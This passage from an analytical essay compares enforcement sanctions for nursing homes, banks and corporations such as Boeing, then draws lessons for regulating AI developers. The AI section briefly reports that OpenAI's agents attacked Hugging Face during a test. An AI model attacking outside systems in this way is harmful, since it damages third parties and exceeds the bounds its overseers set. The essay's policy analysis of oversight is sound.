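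Some figures were more encouraging. Serious faults at the 63 homes fell from an average of 1.8 per home in the first three years to 0.7 in the next three, and the national figures also improved. Better care could explain part of the fall, but GAO had found earlier that inspectors were missing serious problems. In 2005 the share of homes cited for serious problems ranged from 4 percent in Florida to 44 percent in Connecticut, a gap so large that it probably reflects differences between inspectors more than differences between homes.

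### Why expulsion almost never followed

CMS told these homes 123 times that it intended to expel them. Federal rules required 118 of those notices, because a home must leave the programmes if it has not corrected its faults within six months, or within 23 days if residents are in immediate danger. None of the 118 led to an expulsion. The other five notices were at the agency's discretion, and two of them led to expulsions.

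The threat of expulsion may have worked each of the 118 times CMS gave notice, since CMS cancels an expulsion when the home corrects its faults before the deadline, and a home that expected CMS to back down would have had less reason to hurry. But the home had to satisfy inspectors only once before the count started again, so the threat was fairly believable as a punishment for missing a deadline but hardly so for years of bad care. Tesla faced a similar threat in California, where it could escape suspension by dropping a word, though a carmaker that has done so is less likely to reoffend than a home that is short of nurses.

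CMS could even postpone its deadlines. In 2001 it postponed one Texas home's expulsion from April to June, then to July and finally to September, although inspectors kept finding faults such as neglect. The home eventually corrected them, and CMS cancelled the expulsion. Inspectors later cited the home eight more times for harming residents, and it closed voluntarily in 2004.

Officials told GAO that expulsions were prevented or delayed because there might be no other home nearby, moving could traumatise residents, and families wanted their relatives close. They said families and others also lobbied to keep homes open. These fears were much the same as those that had protected bad homes before 1987, so the new sanctions had not removed them.

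GAO checked the first of these reasons, that residents had nowhere else to go, for four of the worst homes and found between 2 and 37 other homes within 10 miles of each. That weakens the claim, though a nearby home helps only if it has a free bed. Leaving a home open also harmed residents. Inspectors counted 21 and 26 instances of harm since 2000 at two homes that closed voluntarily in 2004. An official comparing the two risks would have had to weigh the trauma of one move against years of poor care for current and future residents.

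The middle steps may have made it easier to avoid that comparison. A regulator whose only power is expulsion must either use it or visibly do nothing, but one that can also fine a home can show that it acted after each inspection and put off the decision to expel until the next. An intermediate measure can therefore replace the drastic power it was supposed to support. The record of the 63 homes fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because expulsions were also rare before milder penalties existed.

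Nine of the 63 homes closed voluntarily during the study, and four of them reopened. Some may have closed because they expected to be expelled. Elsewhere, homes have been more likely to leave the public programmes voluntarily in states with stricter enforcement. If the threat of expulsion drove out bad homes, the count of expulsions understates the threat's effect. But a home that chooses its own closing date can go on harming residents until then.

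### When the middle steps have side effects too

Regulators also held back from the tougher intermediate measures. The maximum fine for faults that did not put residents in immediate danger was $3,000 a day. The median fine on the 63 homes was $500 a day in the first three years and $350 in the next three. A CMS official told GAO that the agency hesitated to go above $200 because a higher fine might bankrupt some homes, but admitted that fines that low did not make homes "take notice". The agency also seldom stopped paying for all of a home's residents, because the home would have had much less money for their care.

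Concern for residents had therefore spread from the harshest sanctions to the intermediate ones. A legislature cannot avoid collateral damage by adding milder sanctions if the regulated firm can pass the loss on to the people it looks after.

Delay weakened the fines further. By law, a home did not have to pay until it had finished appealing, and another federal review found that collection took an average of 420 days in appealed cases. Federal mining law requires operators to pay a disputed penalty into a holding account within 30 days, so they gain nothing by stalling. GAO recommended that CMS seek a way to collect earlier from nursing homes.

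The policy of immediate sanctions applied when a home harmed residents, corrected the fault and then harmed residents again. Strangely, a home that never corrected the first fault could escape the immediate sanction for the second. GAO found that inspectors had cited the 63 homes 444 times for harming residents, but the policy had called for immediate sanctions only 69 times. In 15 of those instances, GAO found no record of any sanction. Where sanctions followed, they did not seem to deter much, since 18 of the 27 homes that had triggered the policy did so again.

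### The newest evidence on nursing homes

Fines are still the most common federal enforcement action against nursing homes. In *Just a Slap on the Wrist?*, Schumacher (2026) counted 8,402 in 2023, about 74 percent of the total. For more than half of the homes fined, the year's penalties came to less than 0.25 percent of their revenue from patients. If a home earned $10 million a year from patients and saved $200,000 by leaving nursing posts empty, a fine of 0.25 percent would cost it $25,000 and leave it $175,000 better off.

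The amounts also depend heavily on where a home is. Illinois and New York each have about 4.5 percent of the country's nursing homes, but Illinois homes received 14.6 percent of the fines by value and New York homes received 1.7 percent. Schumacher found little research on whether fines make homes obey the rules, partly because the worst homes receive the most fines, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

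Some fines may be large enough to hurt residents. *The effect of civil money penalties on the financial performance* (Schumacher, 2026) compared the finances of 12,219 homes from 2012 to 2019, in years with and without fines. Profit margins were 0.86 percentage points lower when a home's fines totaled less than one day's operating expenses, and 3.56 points lower when they totaled three days' or more. The average margin was 0.2 percent, and earlier research had linked falling margins to closures.

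The fines alone cannot account for all of that. One day's expenses are about 0.27 percent of a year's, so a fine smaller than one day's expenses could not directly lower the margin by 0.86 points. Legal bills, empty beds or a payment freeze imposed at the same time may explain the rest. The home may also have already been in financial trouble and cut corners because of it. The study gives regulators a reason to check a home's finances before imposing a large fine, but it does not show that fines on this scale ruin homes.

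CMS's special programme for the worst homes, which takes up to 88 at a time, closely resembles the enforcement pyramid. Inspectors visit each home at least every six months. Since 2017, repeated serious faults have brought increasing penalties, and a home that fails to improve may face expulsion. A home "graduates" from the programme after two consecutive routine inspections without a serious fault, provided that inspectors responding to complaints find none either.

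*CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 318 of the 495 homes that graduated from the programme between 2013 and 2022 (64 percent) had a serious fault again within three years. Some relapse is likely, since a few homes will have passed two inspections by luck. But if pressure from the programme had changed how most of these homes were run, fewer should have relapsed so soon.

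The inspector general thought the programme relied too much on fines, which do not require a home to change anything. Homes that kept their improvements after graduating had higher staffing levels. The inspector general therefore asked CMS to use more sanctions that affect how a home operates. According to HHS OIG's recommendation record, CMS disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in June 2026 without action. CMS also declined to consider who owned the homes, although a few owners had several of the worst ones.

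In *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct*, LaPointe (2026) reports that CMS has widened its power to stop health-care providers from billing Medicare, including when a parent company has broken federal rules. Such a rule can reach an owner who would otherwise start again under another name. But it expands the drastic power to cut off billing and does nothing for patients who would then need somewhere else to go.

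Of the sanctions, temporary management deals most directly with that difficulty, because it replaces the people running the home while the residents stay. Federal regulations still list it as a remedy, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition. Yet it was among four lesser-used sanctions that together made up only about 19 percent of the total in 2000–2005. The Institute of Medicine had pointed out in 1986 that a regulator needs a list of qualified managers and money to pay them before it can threaten to install one.

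### How bank regulators lost their discretion

Bank regulators had a different reason to delay. Savings institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned, and they became insolvent. The government's insurance fund did not have enough money to repay the depositors if regulators closed all of these thrifts, so regulators relaxed their standards and let many stay open in the hope that they would recover.

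Waiting made the losses larger. The owners of an insolvent thrift had nothing left to lose and good reason to gamble with insured deposits. If a risky loan paid off, they kept the profit, and if it failed, the insurance fund bore the loss. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) put the insurance funds' losses from the thrift and banking crisis of the 1980s at more than $125 billion.

Regulators did have milder powers over banks, and some evidence suggests these worked when they were tough enough. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, published in 1991, found that banks short of capital were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest actions available, and did not improve under weaker ones. GAO thought regulators could and should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases. Regulators may have chosen stronger action where they expected it to work, so the comparison does not prove that stronger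 action caused the improvement. But it gave Congress a reason to stop leaving the choice to regulators.

A law passed in 1991 tied the regulators' response to a bank's capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. This is the system of prompt corrective action mentioned earlier as a way to commit a regulator in advance. Its main steps are as follows:

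| State of the bank's capital | Response under the 1991 law |
|---|---|
| Below the required minimum | The bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and regulators limit its growth |
| Well below the minimum | Regulators must also take tougher action, such as making the bank raise money or replace its managers |
| Almost gone (2 percent of assets or less) | Regulators must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

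The first two rows are intermediate measures, and the third is the backstop. A bank could no longer assume that regulators would keep negotiating once its capital had run out. Regulators can depart from the 90-day rule only if they decide that something else would work better and the deposit insurer agrees.

### What happened after 2008

The law was meant to keep losses to the insurance fund low, and the financial crisis tested the system severely. By mid-2011, more than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). That is an average of up to about $200 million per failure.

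The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, reported that regulators had applied the rules appropriately this time. It blamed the speed of the economic collapse and the limitations of a system based on capital. American Banker, a trade newspaper, summarised GAO's similar criticism that capital falls only after other signs of trouble appear, so the triggers had done little to save weak banks or limit what they cost the government.

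Capital is a late signal because it falls only when a bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, including $30 million in loans to property developers, and $8 million in capital. A quarter of the developers' loans become worthless, a loss of $7.5 million. Until the bank records that loss, its capital still appears to be 8 percent of its assets. Afterward, only $0.5 million is left, about 0.5 percent of its remaining assets. Regulators must then close the bank, without having had a chance to use the intermediate measures.

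In 1991 GAO had asked for a broader system that also tied enforcement to specific unsafe practices, such as heavy lending to one risky industry, which shows up long before the loans fail. The 1991 law told regulators to set standards for such practices, but the automatic steps depended on capital. GAO's 2011 report argued for modifying the system rather than abandoning it.

The record offers only mixed support for the claim about intermediate measures. The early steps did not rescue many banks, but regulators did use the backstop of closing them. Unlike nursing home regulators, they could close an institution without hurting most of its customers. The deposit insurer typically arranges for another bank to take over the accounts, often over a weekend, and customers can use their money on Monday. If no buyer appears, insurance still covers their deposits up to a limit. This preparation probably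 did more than the milder steps to make closure usable.

The rules worked less well for giant banks. In 2008 the American government rescued several of the largest because it feared their collapse would spread through the economy. Closure had become a realistic prospect for a small bank, but the largest could still expect help. Closing an insolvent bank also does not show that regulators would punish a profitable one, whose owners still have a great deal to lose.

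### From Arthur Andersen to Boeing

Corporate prosecutors learned to fear collateral damage because of what happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. A convicted firm could not audit public companies, and Andersen shut down almost completely. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never done work for Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Many clients had left before the verdict, so the conviction was not the only cause of the collapse.

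The case encouraged prosecutors to make more use of deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors file a criminal charge but suspend the case while the company pays penalties and reforms itself. They drop the charge if the company keeps its promises for a set period. If it doesn't, they can take it to court, often using facts it has already admitted. In theory this is an excellent intermediate measure. It spares the company's workers and customers the effects of a conviction, and it should make the threat of prosecution more believable because much of the case is ready.

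Boeing's case tested that threat. Prosecutors accused the company of deceiving regulators about a flight-control system on its 737 Max aircraft. The system contributed to two crashes, less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing and the Justice Department signed a deferred prosecution agreement. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up proper controls against fraud.

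At first the department escalated, much as the theory predicts. Boeing agreed to plead guilty instead of going to trial. But Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea terms in December 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported. The department could have negotiated another plea or gone to trial. Instead, under a new administration, it agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November.

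The final deal was another agreement that let Boeing avoid prosecution, even though the company had broken an earlier one. In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest an additional $1.1 billion, according to Fortune (2025), covering fines, compensation for victims' families and spending on safety and quality. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant.

O'Connor did not think dismissing the case was in the public interest, but said he had no authority to refuse, according to Reuters' *U.S. judge approves DOJ decision to drop Boeing criminal case* (2025). He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", FlightGlobal reported. Sack (2025), in *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*, sees the case as a lesson in how much discretion prosecutors have and how little judges can do about it. The 1991 banking law at least made regulators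 justify a decision not to close a failing bank, but no comparable rule made prosecutors take Boeing to trial after it broke its agreement.

Concern about collateral damage may have influenced the department's decision to drop the case. Experts said a conviction could have put Boeing's status as a federal contractor at risk, according to Fortune (2025). Boeing builds military aircraft that the government could not easily buy elsewhere, and it and its suppliers employ many thousands of people. But the views of outsiders do not establish the department's reasons. Boeing had been willing to plead guilty a year earlier, which suggests that it expected to survive a conviction. Agencies can choose to keep buying from a convicted contractor, whereas Andersen could not keep auditing public companies.

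The Boeing case is good evidence that regulators can end up using an intermediate measure in place of a more drastic one, because prosecutors found a breach and still settled for another agreement. It is weaker evidence that this usually happens. In 2024 the threat of prosecution was strong enough that Boeing agreed to plead guilty, and the case might have ended in a conviction under a different judge or administration.

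### Which lessons apply to AI

Harm in nursing homes usually happens slowly enough for an inspector to come back. A pressure sore develops over days or weeks, and a home short of staff this month will probably still be short next month. Some AI harms are also slow, such as biased decisions about benefits or misleading claims about a car. Regulators of those systems should expect the same cycle of brief improvement and relapse, and base penalties on a company's record over several years. A single successful test should not erase that record. Other AI harms happen too quickly for periodic inspections. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a single test, and a regulator on an annual inspection schedule would have learned of it months later.

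AI developers also replace their products quickly. A nursing home that fails two inspections still has the same building and much the same staff, but a developer may have withdrawn the offending model before the regulator returns. A rule that counts violations separately for each model would give the company a clean record with every release. Counting them by company would avoid this, just as checking who owns a nursing home can prevent a bad operator from starting afresh.

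Regulators oversee thousands of nursing homes and banks, and they make so many decisions that firms can learn what to expect by watching how others are treated. There are only a few leading AI developers, so they may go years without seeing a regulator use a particular power, and the first case will influence their expectations far more than any single nursing home's expulsion could. Each developer also has so many customers that closing it would be more like closing a giant bank than a small one.

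Automatic triggers depend on a measurement. Capital is an imperfect signal, but banks calculate it by common rules and regulators can check the accounts. No comparable number exists for the danger of an AI model. A company could dispute the estimates behind Mehta's proposed score, for example. Accidents would be easier to count, but like bad loans, they appear in the figures only after the damage has begun.

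Triggers based on conduct would be more practical. A law could require a response when a developer refuses access to testers, misses a deadline for fixing a known weakness or runs a dangerous test without isolating it from the internet. A regulator can establish these facts even if people disagree about how dangerous the model is, so it could impose an intermediate measure before anyone is hurt. GAO wanted similar triggers for banks in 1991.

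A regulator can close a small bank because another bank has already agreed to serve its customers. Businesses that use an AI model seldom have a replacement arranged, and their work is harder to move than an account balance. In a short emergency, a regulator might avoid the move by putting an outside supervisor in charge of the model while it kept running, much as a temporary manager can run a nursing home. But few people outside the leading developers would know how to run such a model safely, and most of those who did would probably work for its competitors.
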